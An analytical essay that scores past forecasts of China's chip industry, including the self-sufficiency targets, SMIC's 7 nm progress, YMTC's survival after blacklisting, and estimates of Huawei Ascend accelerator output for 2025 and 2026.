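In 2015 China's government set a target for the country to make 70% of its own chips by 2025. The actual share in 2025 was about 20%. In 2022 the research firm TrendForce warned that YMTC, China's flash memory maker, might give up its main product by 2024, but in 2026 YMTC became the world's third-largest supplier of that product. People have badly overestimated and underestimated the industry, though one firm predicted China's 2025 share to within a few percentage points almost five years ahead.

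### The 70% target

The target of 70% self-sufficiency in chip production comes from Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for leading the world in advanced industries (Ding, 2020, *China ‘Unlikely’ to Reach Goal of 70% Self-Sufficiency in Chip Production*). IC Insights, an American market research firm, never expected China to reach it. In *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its “Made in China 2025” Goals* (2021), it put self-sufficiency at 15.9% in 2020 and predicted 19.4% for 2025.

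TechInsights now publishes the McClean Report, formerly IC Insights' annual review. *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) estimates that fabs in China would make $33.6 billion of chips that year, equal to 18.4% of China's $183.0 billion chip market. The official target was 3.8 times that share, and IC Insights' forecast was one percentage point above it.

Simple extrapolation would have predicted the share about as accurately as IC Insights did. The share rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 15.9% in 2020, and extending that trend gives 18.8% for 2025. But the result depends on the period chosen. According to IC Insights' *China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal* (2020), the share rose only from 15.1% in 2014 to 15.7% in 2019, and extrapolating from those years gives about 16.5%.

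IC Insights did much worse on dollar amounts. *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022) forecast that production in China would grow from $31.2 billion in 2021 to $58.2 billion in 2026. At a steady growth rate, that means about $51 billion in 2025, 53% more than TechInsights' figure. The forecast also implied a Chinese market of about $254 billion in 2025, which was 39% too high. Because both amounts were too high, the implied share was only two percentage points too high. The error in production matters more here because estimating AI chip output requires the amount rather than the share.

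The $33.6 billion may itself be too low. SMIC had sales of $9.3 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). YMTC's parent company had revenue of 63.18 billion yuan, or almost $9 billion, according to the prospectus figures in Nordqvist's *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (2026). That leaves about $15 billion for CXMT, Hua Hong and every foreign-owned fab in the country, but IC Insights estimated that the foreign-owned fabs alone made $18.9 billion of chips in 2021.

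If foreign companies' output hasn't fallen since then, adding only SMIC and YMTC brings the share to about 20%, and CXMT would push it higher. TechInsights may also count revenue differently, for example by leaving out part of the price of finished storage drives. IC Insights' forecast could therefore have been slightly too low rather than slightly too high, but no plausible correction brings the share close to 70%.

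Other definitions of self-sufficiency give very different numbers. Chinese-owned companies' output equalled only 6.6% of the market in 2021, because foreign companies ran most of the production. China's progress looks much better when measured in chips instead of dollars. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that output rose from 108.72 billion chips in 2015 to 484.28 billion in 2025, but a cheap power-management chip and an Ascend count equally in those totals.

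Export controls explain little of the shortfall. The share had to rise by about five points a year to get from 15.1% in 2014 to 70% in 2025. It rose by 0.6 points in total over the first five years, before the strictest controls existed.

It is unclear whether China met its target of a 30% market share for domestic chipmaking tools in 2025. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites China Semiconductor Industry Association data that put the share at 35%, which is presumably the source of the 35% that CSIS gives. But toolmakers' revenues suggest that the corresponding figure for 2024 was too high. The 2025 figure may be too high for the same reason, in which case the industry may have missed this target as well.

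### Fabs that never opened

Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) was meant to be one of China's most advanced chipmakers. It started in Wuhan in late 2017 with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) and intended to make logic chips at 14 nm, 7 nm and below, according to Caixin Global (2021). It hired a former TSMC executive, Chiang Shang-Yi, to run it. Peng's *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* quotes the company's website as expecting a production line to make 30,000 chips a month. That must mean wafers, since a single wafer can hold hundreds of chips.

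The South China Morning Post found in 2021 that the project had not produced a single chip. Its planned output of 30,000 wafers a month would have been a large addition, since estimates of China's total advanced capacity at the end of 2025 range from about 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

It's less clear how much money HSMC lost. Peng writes that all 128 billion yuan vanished, but that was the planned investment. *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions* (Tom's Hardware) lists HSMC as having run out of funds, so most of that planned sum probably never arrived.

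Tom's Hardware lists other failures. A $1.8 billion memory plant in Huaian went bankrupt, and a $2.8 billion plan to convert it into a foundry fell through when the buyer didn't pay. A $6.3 billion image-sensor fab in the same city stalled before completion. Jiangsu Zhongjing Aerospace planned two fabs but got no further than a PowerPoint presentation.

These projects are on the list because they failed, so the list can't be used to estimate how often announced fabs fail. Eight failures would be a failure rate of 50% if companies had announced 16 projects, but 10% if they had announced 80. Most of the projects described here planned to make image sensors or unusual memory, so their failures are also weak evidence about advanced logic.

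A better test would start with a list compiled before the outcomes were known. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) could provide such a list. It counts about 30 Chinese fab and packaging projects since 2020, including new SMIC fabs in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's lobby group, published the report with Boston Consulting Group (BCG). An analyst could check each project a few years later and calculate what share had been completed.

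China's chip industry grew quickly while these projects were failing. Le, writing in the South China Morning Post about the SIA and BCG report, says the country's wafer capacity increased three-fold between 2012 and 2022. Analysts should therefore heavily discount an individual announcement from a new company, but the failures are a poor reason to expect the whole industry to stop growing.

### SMIC and the 7 nm barrier

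When the US government blacklisted SMIC in December 2020, it said it would normally refuse licences for tools uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm and below. Although this was a policy aim rather than a forecast, it encouraged the expectation that SMIC would stay above 7 nm for a long time. People rarely attached a date or a probability to that expectation, so it is hard to score.

Evidence against the forecast emerged within two years. In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, TechInsights reported in 2022 that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology for a Bitcoin-mining chip. Such chips are fairly easy to make with a new process because they repeat one small circuit many times and need little memory. TechInsights wrote only that the chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" with scaled-down memory cells.

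Some people doubted that SMIC's process deserved to be called 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared its main dimensions with those of TSMC's 10 nm process. SMIC's transistor gates and one of its fine wiring layers had the same spacing as TSMC's, but its fins (the raised strips of silicon that form the transistors) were farther apart. On those measurements alone, SMIC had at best matched TSMC's 10 nm process.

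TechInsights concluded that the chip was 7 nm after comparing it directly with one from TSMC. The title of its follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, overstates the result, because SMIC had Dutch scanners and American deposition tools and lacked only the most advanced equipment, including EUV. TSMC's original 7 nm process hadn't used EUV either, so anyone who thought SMIC needed it to reach 7 nm had overlooked a good precedent.

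Huawei's release of the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023 removed most of the remaining doubt about SMIC's 7 nm-class process. SMIC had used that process to make the phone's main processor. A phone processor is a much harder test than a mining chip because it combines many kinds of circuit with a lot of memory and has to sell in the millions.

Whether the controls failed is a separate question. TechInsights pointed out in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that developing a process takes years and that SMIC had long been working on 7 nm. The mining chip also appeared before the much broader controls of October 2022.

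Forecasts that export controls would make SMIC slower and less profitable were much more accurate than forecasts that it would stop advancing. SMIC's later progress has been slow. TechInsights put it four years behind the leaders in 2023 and six years behind in its discussion of N+3. If those assessments are about three years apart, SMIC advanced by roughly one year in that time. Its 7 nm production also seems to be expensive. TrendForce relays reports that 7 nm yields were hurting SMIC's profits, and the company's gross margin fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

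### YMTC's predicted exit

YMTC makes 3D NAND, the flash memory used in phones and solid-state drives. The United States put the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in December 2022. The next day, TrendForce warned in *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) that the company was at risk of leaving the 3D NAND market by 2024.

TrendForce reasoned that YMTC would struggle to get parts and technical support from American toolmakers, so it would have trouble raising yields on its 128-layer and 232-layer products. YMTC would lose market share as competitors moved on to more layers and lower costs. TrendForce wrote that YMTC would have to get off the list to avoid this. Otherwise it might go back to an older type of flash memory or start making logic chips on mature processes.

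The deadline was less firm than the press release suggests. The title of the underlying research note, TrendForce's *YMTC Officially Included in Entity List on 12/15* (2022), continues "May Fade Out from 3D NAND Market after 2024", and "after 2024" sets no date by which the forecast could be judged wrong.

TrendForce's forecast looked right for about a year. Nordqvist, citing the prospectus, reports that YMTC's parent lost 19.18 billion yuan in 2023, more than its revenue of 18.74 billion. In 2024, its revenue rose to 45.20 billion yuan and it made a profit of 6.77 billion. It also spent about 96 billion yuan on long-term assets such as fabs and tools between the start of 2023 and March 2026, which a company leaving the market would be unlikely to do.

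By the second quarter of 2026, YMTC had 14% of world NAND shipments and had narrowly passed Japan's Kioxia to take third place (Counterpoint Research, 2026). It was mass-producing 267-layer memory and developing versions with more than 300 layers (권, 2026). TrendForce had expected competitors to be making memory with 200 to 300 layers by 2024. TrendForce may therefore have been right that YMTC would fall behind technically, but a lag of a year or two didn't force the company out of the market.

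Revenue overstates the recovery. YMTC's parent had revenue of 47.04 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, about three times its quarterly average for 2025. But *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026) cites a Reuters report that YMTC's average selling price was 173% higher than in 2025. A price 2.73 times as high accounts for nearly all of the increase in revenue and implies that volume rose by only about 9%.

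The market trackers also disagree about how well YMTC was doing. Counterpoint Research's *Global NAND Memory Market Share* (2026) gives it 11% of industry revenue in the second quarter of 2025. A DIGITIMES report, reposted by NewMaxx (2025) as *US sanctions push YMTC’s NAND share below 5% in 2Q25*, put its market share below 5% that quarter. Depending on the tracker, someone checking TrendForce's warning in late 2025 could have concluded that it was slowly coming true or had already failed.

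Even one tracker's figure for the same quarter can change. Counterpoint put YMTC's share of NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026 at 14% in August but 16.5% in October, according to *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (권, 2026).

TrendForce's mistake has two good explanations. First, flash memory depends less on the best lithography than logic chips or DRAM do, so Chinese companies can rely more on domestic tools, as the semiconductor professor Lee Jong-hwan argues in *China's YMTC Nears Top 3 in NAND Market, Korean Giants Shift Strategy*. Second, YMTC uses a technique called Xtacking, in which it makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then joins them. According to the October article by 권, this let YMTC add layers using equipment it already had. Neither advantage would necessarily help an AI chipmaker, so YMTC's survival is only weak evidence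 that SMIC can get around the same controls.

### Forecasts that haven't come due

YMTC aims to be the world's largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027, according to *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026). Samsung had 25% of shipments in the second quarter of 2026. YMTC's shipments had grown by 22% in a year. If they kept growing at that rate for another six quarters and no other supplier grew, YMTC's share would be about 18% based on Counterpoint's August figure, or 21% based on its October figure. To overtake Samsung, YMTC would need to grow much faster, or Samsung would have to shrink.

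The forecast for CXMT, the DRAM maker, is harder to judge. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected it to reach about 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, July 2026) described the company as still expanding, which is consistent with that forecast but doesn't confirm it. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reported that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.71 billion yuan, seven times as much as a year earlier. The company credited higher prices as well as higher capacity and yields, so, as with YMTC, the number of wafers can't be worked out from revenue.

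TrendForce's forecast of China's share of older-generation chip capacity in 2027 rose by six percentage points in two months, before there was any outcome to check it against. In October 2023, TrendForce's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) forecast a share of 33%. In December, a TrendForce release on Business Wire forecast 39%. If the starting point was still 29%, the predicted gain grew from four points to ten. Part of the change could come from definitions, because TrendForce described mature processes as ">28nm" in October and as 28 nm and older in December.

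The available data for 2026 fit the lower number, 33%, a little better. For China's share of mature capacity to rise from 29% to 33% in four years, its capacity has to grow about 3% a year faster than the world's, and to reach 39% it has to grow almost 8% a year faster. SMIC's total capacity grew 5.5% in the first nine months of 2026, or about 7% a year, while SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* has total world capacity growing 5% in 2026.

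The comparison is rough because SMIC is only one company and SEMI's total includes memory and advanced logic. SMIC also grew by about 12% in 2025, so one slower year doesn't rule out the higher forecast.

In a longer-range forecast of nearly the same measure for SIA and BCG, Varadarajan and colleagues put China's share of logic capacity at 28 nm and older at 33% in 2022 and project 37% for 2032. Their 2022 figure already equals TrendForce's October forecast for 2027, so the two groups must be counting different fabs. Anyone who scores these forecasts in 2027 will have to use each forecaster's own definition.

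The same report warned that supply and demand for mature chips could become more unbalanced, and that heavy state investment could lead to oversupply. China had no oversupply by mid-2026. Hsiao writes that Chinese contract chipmakers ran at full capacity and raised prices at mature nodes in the first half of the year, largely because Chinese customers were buying Chinese wafers. Oversupply could still develop when more fabs open.

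SIA and BCG's projection for advanced chips matters most for AI. Le reports that they projected China would have 2% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2032 and the United States would have 28%. Varadarajan and colleagues put almost all sub-10 nm capacity in Taiwan and South Korea in 2022. They left out fabs that process fewer than 5,000 wafers a month, which may be why SMIC's early 7 nm production doesn't appear.

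Nobody seems to have published a measured share for 2026, but the projection's own numbers allow a rough check. The projected American share of 28% is 14 times China's 2%, so if China stayed at its end-2025 level of 20,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers a month, the United States would need 280,000 to 700,000. That would be 8–21% of the American capacity that Varadarajan and colleagues project for 2032, about 3.4 million wafers a month across all processes, which seems possible.

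Nikkei Asia's sources say China intends to reach 100,000 wafers. If it did, the United States would need 1.4 million, or about 41% of its projected total, for the projection to hold. The projection would then look too low for China. It could be roughly right only if China's advanced capacity grows slowly from here or the rest of the world builds far more than SIA and BCG expected.

Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a much more optimistic forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035. This doesn't necessarily contradict SIA and BCG, since it compares Chinese production with Chinese demand rather than world capacity. If export controls kept China's use of advanced chips down to 3% of the world's supply, making 2% of that supply would be enough for 66% self-sufficiency.

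### Do the errors follow a pattern?

The table leaves out forecasts that are still running and the expectation about SMIC, which had no number or date.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later figure | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government, 2015: share of its chip market made in China in 2025 | 70% | 18.4% (TechInsights' estimate) | 3.8 times too high |
| IC Insights, 2021: the same share | 19.4% | 18.4% (the same estimate) | 1 point too high |
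| IC Insights, 2022: value of chips made in China in 2025 | About $51 billion (interpolated) | $33.6 billion (the same estimate) | 53% too high |
| HSMC, after 2017: monthly output | 30,000 wafers | None | Total |
| Chinese target for domestic chipmaking tools in 2025 | 30% | 35% (industry association) | 5 points too low, if the data are right |
| TrendForce, 2022: YMTC in 3D NAND | At risk of leaving by 2024 | 14% of shipments in 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Wrong direction |

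Targets and announcements tend to be too high. A government sets a target partly to attract money and effort, and a new company has to impress investors and officials. Neither loses much by naming a number that is too large.

Predictions that a Chinese company couldn't make something have tended to be too pessimistic. In both the SMIC and YMTC cases, forecasters seem to have assumed that losing certain tools or suppliers would make production impossible, when it mostly made production harder. The companies worked around the losses by using more process steps, a different design or older equipment. Forecasters could easily make the same error with HBM, because a company that can't make a product well can often still make some of it.

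IC Insights overestimated the value of China's chip production by half. SMIC has made 7 nm chips since at least 2022, but it is still uncertain whether it can process even 20,000 advanced wafers a month. A reasonable working hypothesis, based on only a few cases, is that China will make a restricted chip sooner than sceptics predict, but in smaller numbers than its own targets suggest.

What a forecast tried to predict explains its accuracy better than how far ahead it looked. IC Insights' five-year forecast of China's share of its own chip market did well, while TrendForce's two-year forecast for YMTC was wrong. China's share changes slowly, so even a mediocre method gets close. Whether one company survives a blacklisting is harder to predict because it can depend on a single engineering workaround or a change in memory prices.

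A TechInsights forecaster with almost 50 years of experience writes that the assumptions behind a solid forecast can now collapse over a weekend, and advises colleagues to settle for getting the direction right. That would be a sensible standard for chip sales, but TrendForce got even the direction wrong.

### Memorable failures and later policy changes

People remember HSMC because it was a scandal and the YMTC warning because it was so far off. They rarely revisit a forecast that missed by a percentage point. A collection of well-known misses therefore exaggerates how often forecasts are wrong by a large factor. TrendForce publishes many forecasts every year, so its record on YMTC is weak evidence of its average accuracy.

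The checkable cases are also unusual. YMTC's results became public because its parent applied to list its shares, which companies tend to do when business is good. SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm output, so nobody can properly check the forecasts that matter most for AI chips.

A forecast can also be wrong because governments change the rules after it is published. TrendForce first expected YMTC's output, measured in bits of memory, to grow by 60% in 2023. It cut this to 18%, and then to a 7% decline once the company was on the Entity List. If output did fall, the original forecast was far too high, but it may have been a good estimate of how much YMTC would have grown without the listing.

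SIA and BCG could also prove right partly by luck. They projected in May 2024 that China would have 2% of advanced capacity in 2032. If it does, the cause might be controls that Washington adopted later.

Forecasts are easier to judge when forecasters state the policy they assume. For example, an analyst could give two estimates of SMIC's capacity in 2028, one assuming the MATCH Act passes with its ban on servicing and one assuming it doesn't. Only the estimate whose assumption came true should count towards the analyst's record, and the analyst's guess about whether Congress would pass the bill should be scored separately.

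## How accurate were forecasts of Huawei's accelerator output?

Most forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output came within about 15% of later estimates, which put it at roughly 800,000 Ascends. The US Commerce Department's forecast was a quarter of that. Forecasts for 2026 range from 250,000 to 1.5 million, and Huawei's statements in the autumn suggest the top of that range is too high. No outsider has counted the chips in either year, so a forecast can look accurate partly because later estimates drew on it.

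### The forecasts for 2025

Analysts disagreed even about the starting point, Huawei's output in 2024. Epoch AI lists estimates for the 910B that range from 200,000 (the Financial Times) to 450,000 (SemiAnalysis and Bernstein). Its own estimate is 400,000, plus 50,000 of the newer 910C.

In spring 2025, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities predicted that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips that year, according to TechNode. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in June that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000. His assessment was "at or below 200,000", which is a ceiling rather than a best guess.

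A figure of about 750,000 also circulated. It comes from multiplying the 1 million 910Cs that Huawei's TSMC dies could supply by the 75% packaging yield that CSIS reported.

| Forecaster | Published | Figure | What it counts | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS (derived) | Early 2025 | 750,000 | 910Cs that the TSMC dies could supply, in no particular year | Dies ÷ 2 × packaging yield |
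| Mizuho | Spring 2025 | 700,000 | Shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C | Not given; assumes a yield of about 30% |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascends that Huawei could make | Not given |
| JP Morgan | 2025 | 600,000–650,000 | Dies from Chinese fabs, not accelerators | Count at the wafer stage |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments of the 910B and 910C | Supply model limited by memory |
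| Bloomberg | September 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs only | Reporting on Huawei's plans |

Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 accelerators. Mizuho's forecast was about 12% below that, and the one from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis was within 1%. But SemiAnalysis published its figure when two thirds of the year was over, and Epoch AI's estimate relies on that figure, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Bernstein's figure of 700,000 is a better guide to how far apart the analysts were.

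Another later estimate, from the market research firm IDC, put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 812,000 accelerator cards, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展*. IDC's figure for Cambricon, about 116,000, is close to the 117,436 units that Cambricon reported selling. This makes IDC's Huawei estimate more credible, unless IDC took the Cambricon figure from the company's accounts.

IDC's figure for Nvidia probably includes less powerful cards as well as flagships. IDC puts Nvidia's 2025 shipments in China at about 2.2 million cards, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million flagship AI chips worldwide. Nvidia is very unlikely to have sent half of its flagships to China in a year when Washington blocked its main Chinese product for months. If IDC counts Huawei's cards the same way, its figure of 812,000 includes some small inference cards, and the match with SemiAnalysis's 805,000 is partly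 a coincidence.

### Was the Commerce Department wrong?

The simplest differences in definition don't explain the gap. Even if Kessler meant only 910Cs, his figure is below Bloomberg's 300,000 and far below Epoch AI's 600,000. If he meant dies, the gap is larger, because Epoch AI's 800,000 Ascends contain 1.4 million dies. His figure was also for what Huawei could make, which should normally be at least as much as it ships.

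But a company with a stockpile can ship more than it can make, and Huawei had a stockpile of TSMC dies. Kessler's number looks reasonable if he counted only accelerators with Chinese-made logic dies. At a 75% packaging yield, JP Morgan's 600,000–650,000 Chinese dies would give about 225,000 to 245,000 finished 910Cs. The stockpile figures give a similar number. If TSMC supplied 2 million dies, SMIC had about 600,000 left to make over 2024 and 2025, enough for 225,000 910Cs. Kessler was also answering lawmakers' concerns about China's progress in making advanced chips, so it would have been natural for him to count only Chinese-made ones.

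Epoch AI's narrower reading, which requires an entirely Chinese supply chain, would make his figure much too high if taken literally, because China made so little HBM in 2025. If CXMT's HBM lines grew steadily from zero to 5,000 wafers a month over the year, they would have supplied enough memory for about 17,000 910Cs, assuming a five-month lag and the yield implied by Epoch AI's 2026 estimate.

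Patel and colleagues rejected Kessler's figure of 200,000 as "significantly off the mark". If their forecast of nearly 2.5 million SMIC dies was right, the figure was far too low even as an estimate of what Chinese fabs could supply.

Huawei's own announcements provide a check on the forecasts that doesn't depend on any analyst. In September 2025, Huawei said it had shipped more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs that year (Huawei, 2025). A SuperPoD links many Ascend chips so that they work as one computer. A full one of this type holds 384 910Cs, so 300 full ones would hold about 115,000. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒* (李, 2026) reports that more than 750 were in commercial use by July 2026.

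If the number of SuperPoDs grew steadily between those dates, it was about 455 at the end of 2025, and they would have held about 175,000 910Cs. A total of 200,000 Ascends for the year would then leave only 25,000 for all the smaller servers and 910Bs combined. Some of the SuperPoDs may have been smaller than full size, and some of their chips may date from 2024, but 200,000 still looks too low.

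Kessler's figure of 200,000 was almost certainly wrong as a forecast of how many Ascends Huawei would deliver, probably by a factor of about four. It may have been close as a count of accelerators with SMIC dies, but Kessler deserves limited credit for that, because almost any forecast looks good if its readers can choose the definition afterwards.

### Similar totals for different reasons

The forecasts of 700,000 to 805,000 are similar in total but differ widely on where the chips came from. SemiAnalysis's count of SMIC's Ascend dies is about four times JP Morgan's. In Mizuho's forecast, as TechNode describes it, SMIC mass-produces the 910C and low yields limit shipments. The CSIS calculation uses only TSMC's dies. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei had plenty of dies from both SMIC and TSMC but too little memory.

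These explanations lead to different predictions of later output. If yield was the limit, as Mizuho thought, an improvement from 30% to 40% would raise output by a third. If most dies came from TSMC, output would fall when the stock ran out unless SMIC replaced them. If memory was the limit, neither a higher yield nor the loss of TSMC dies would change output much. An accurate forecast of the 2025 total therefore doesn't show that its author understood what was limiting production.

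The CSIS figure was also accurate partly by luck. CSIS was describing a stockpile, not predicting a year's production. Its calculation leaves out SMIC's dies and assumes that Huawei puts every TSMC die into a 910C, although Huawei was also selling single-die 910Bs.

### The forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 differ by a factor of six, partly because they rest on different assumptions about memory.

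Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to double 910C production to about 600,000 in 2026, and to make up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. That is enough dies for 800,000 two-die accelerators before packaging losses. Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million is for accelerators, not dies, and is equivalent to 3 million dies. Bloomberg's upper figure is therefore little more than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

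| Source | Published | Figure for 2026 | What it counts | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs | Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | 600,000 | 910Cs | Huawei's plan |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies for all Ascends | Huawei's plan |
| The Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend shipments | Huawei's expectation |
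| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends produced | Memory supply and a reported shipment plan |
| 华尔街见闻 | September 2026 | Over 1 million | Cards from one unnamed Chinese company | Industry information |

The unnamed company is probably Huawei. In IDC's data for 2025, the next-largest Chinese supplier, Alibaba's T-Head, shipped only about 265,000 cards.

### What Huawei said in the autumn of 2026

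Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters around the company's September conference that there were not many 950PRs on the market, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. He said SuperPoDs built from the 950DT were still in testing, and he expected volume supply at the end of the year or early in 2027.

Those remarks fit poorly with an output of 1.5 million. Half of Epoch AI's total consists of 950PRs, and at an even pace Huawei would have shipped more than 500,000 of them by late September. That would be about two thirds of its entire output in 2025, which Xu would hardly have called a small volume. Another 320,000 units are 950DTs, many of which may not reach customers until 2027. (Epoch AI counts production, so chips that Huawei finishes in December and delivers in January would still belong to 2026.)

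Other statements suggest higher volumes. Xu said that a cluster of 256,000 chips was already being deployed and tested. If Huawei filled it with 950DTs, it would use 80% of the number of those chips that Epoch AI estimated. Wang Tao, another rotating chairman, said at the conference that SuperPoDs based on the 950 had entered commercial use at scale. But a cluster under deployment can be mostly empty, and Huawei did not say how many chips were installed.

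Under the rough assumption that Huawei makes half of the 950PRs, a third of the 950DTs and all of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate, its 2026 total would be about 910,000. A figure of about 1 million looks easier to defend than 1.5 million, though a very strong fourth quarter could still bring output up to the higher figure.

The evidence of a shortage is much stronger than the evidence about volume. Xu said Huawei was supplying as many Ascends as its suppliers could produce, and he urged them to make more, faster. The 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) reports that Xu expects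 global AI chip supply to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's supply possibly later.

Because accelerators are in short supply, Huawei probably has few unsold, and its shipments should be a good guide to its production. But customers would be waiting for chips whether Huawei made 900,000 or 1.5 million, so the shortage doesn't show which figure is right.

Xu's claim that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China doesn't help much either. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). At about $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips in the quarter. Huawei could exceed that rate by selling 150,000 Ascends a year, although it would need to sell more if smuggled Nvidia chips were counted.

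### Which forecasts can be scored?

SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend accelerators in 2026 than in 2025 if no more foreign HBM arrived. Epoch AI thinks some did arrive. If so, the forecast can't be tested directly against Huawei's actual output.

Epoch AI's breakdown still allows an approximate test. Without the 230,000 chips that depend on smuggled memory, its estimate for 2026 falls from 1.5 million to about 1.27 million. That would still be a large increase on the 805,000 made in 2025, so on Epoch AI's numbers SemiAnalysis was wrong even under its own condition. But the increase comes entirely from the 950PR. Without that chip's 750,000 units, the total is 520,000, which is clearly below 2025, though the fall is smaller than SemiAnalysis expected. SemiAnalysis may therefore have been right about accelerators with HBM and wrong about Ascends as a whole. If Huawei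 made only half of the planned 950PRs, the total without smuggled memory would be about 895,000, not much above the 2025 level.

SemiAnalysis also forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. 虎嗅网 reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September 2026 that China's advanced chip capacity could cover Huawei's phone plans but still couldn't meet fast-growing demand. This counts only slightly against the forecast, because wafers can fall short of total demand while memory remains the tighter limit on finished accelerators.

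The prediction that Huawei would use up its TSMC dies by about mid-2026 is easier to test in principle, because it doesn't depend on policy or smuggling. Enough teardowns of recent 910Cs would show whether it was right.

Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 910Cs can also be scored if there is a way to count the chips, but it looks too high so far. More than 1,000 SuperPoDs with 910Cs were in use by mid-September 2026, up from the roughly 300 that Huawei had shipped a year earlier. At 384 chips each, the increase would be about 270,000 910Cs in twelve months. Smaller servers would add to that, but Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 for 2026 seems closer. Missing a production plan isn't quite the same as making a bad forecast, since Huawei may have decided to make more of the newer chips.

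Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million can be checked once full-year estimates appear, but the check will be weak if those estimates rely on the same shipment plan as the forecast. Separate counts for each chip model would be more useful, because the forecast total could be nearly right even if Epoch AI underestimated the 910C and overestimated the 950PR.

### What the forecasters stood to gain

Kessler was defending export controls to lawmakers who feared that China was catching up, and a low estimate of Huawei's output suggested that the controls were working. That incentive makes his number worth checking, but it doesn't show that he chose it for effect. He also warned the lawmakers against "a false sense of security" and said that China was catching up quickly, which an official who only wanted to advertise success would have left out.

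Nvidia has the opposite interest. A strong Huawei supports its case that export limits reduce American companies' sales without stopping China. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia warned that its difficulty competing in China's data-centre market was helping rivals win customers and developers, according to 虎嗅网. Nvidia knows more about lost customers than most outsiders do, and the law penalises false statements to investors. Still, the warning is about customers and developers, so it isn't a basis for estimating the number of Ascend chips.

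Banks publish forecasts to help clients trade shares and to win their business. Rakesh's clients presumably cared more about how Huawei would affect Nvidia's sales than about which company had made Huawei's dies. Analysts also take less risk by staying close to other analysts' figures, which may be one reason Mizuho and Bernstein both arrived at 700,000.

SemiAnalysis sells research, so it gains from detailed and surprising numbers. It also openly argues for tighter controls, and wrote in its article that no HBM should reach China. A forecast that Huawei's output would collapse without foreign memory supports that recommendation. But its high figure for 2025 made the controls look ineffective, and its subscribers can hold it accountable for past numbers. SemiAnalysis and Kessler both favour controls, yet their estimates for the same year differ by a factor of four, so a forecaster's policy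 position is a poor guide to whether its forecast is too high or too low.

Huawei benefits when customers believe its Ascend chips are popular and suppliers believe expansion will be profitable. Its claims of overwhelming demand and a market share above Nvidia's encourage both beliefs. Xu's remark about the small volume of 950PRs deserves more weight than the rest of what he said, because it doesn't obviously help Huawei with either group and may lead customers to order from someone else.

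### How much depends on the unit count?

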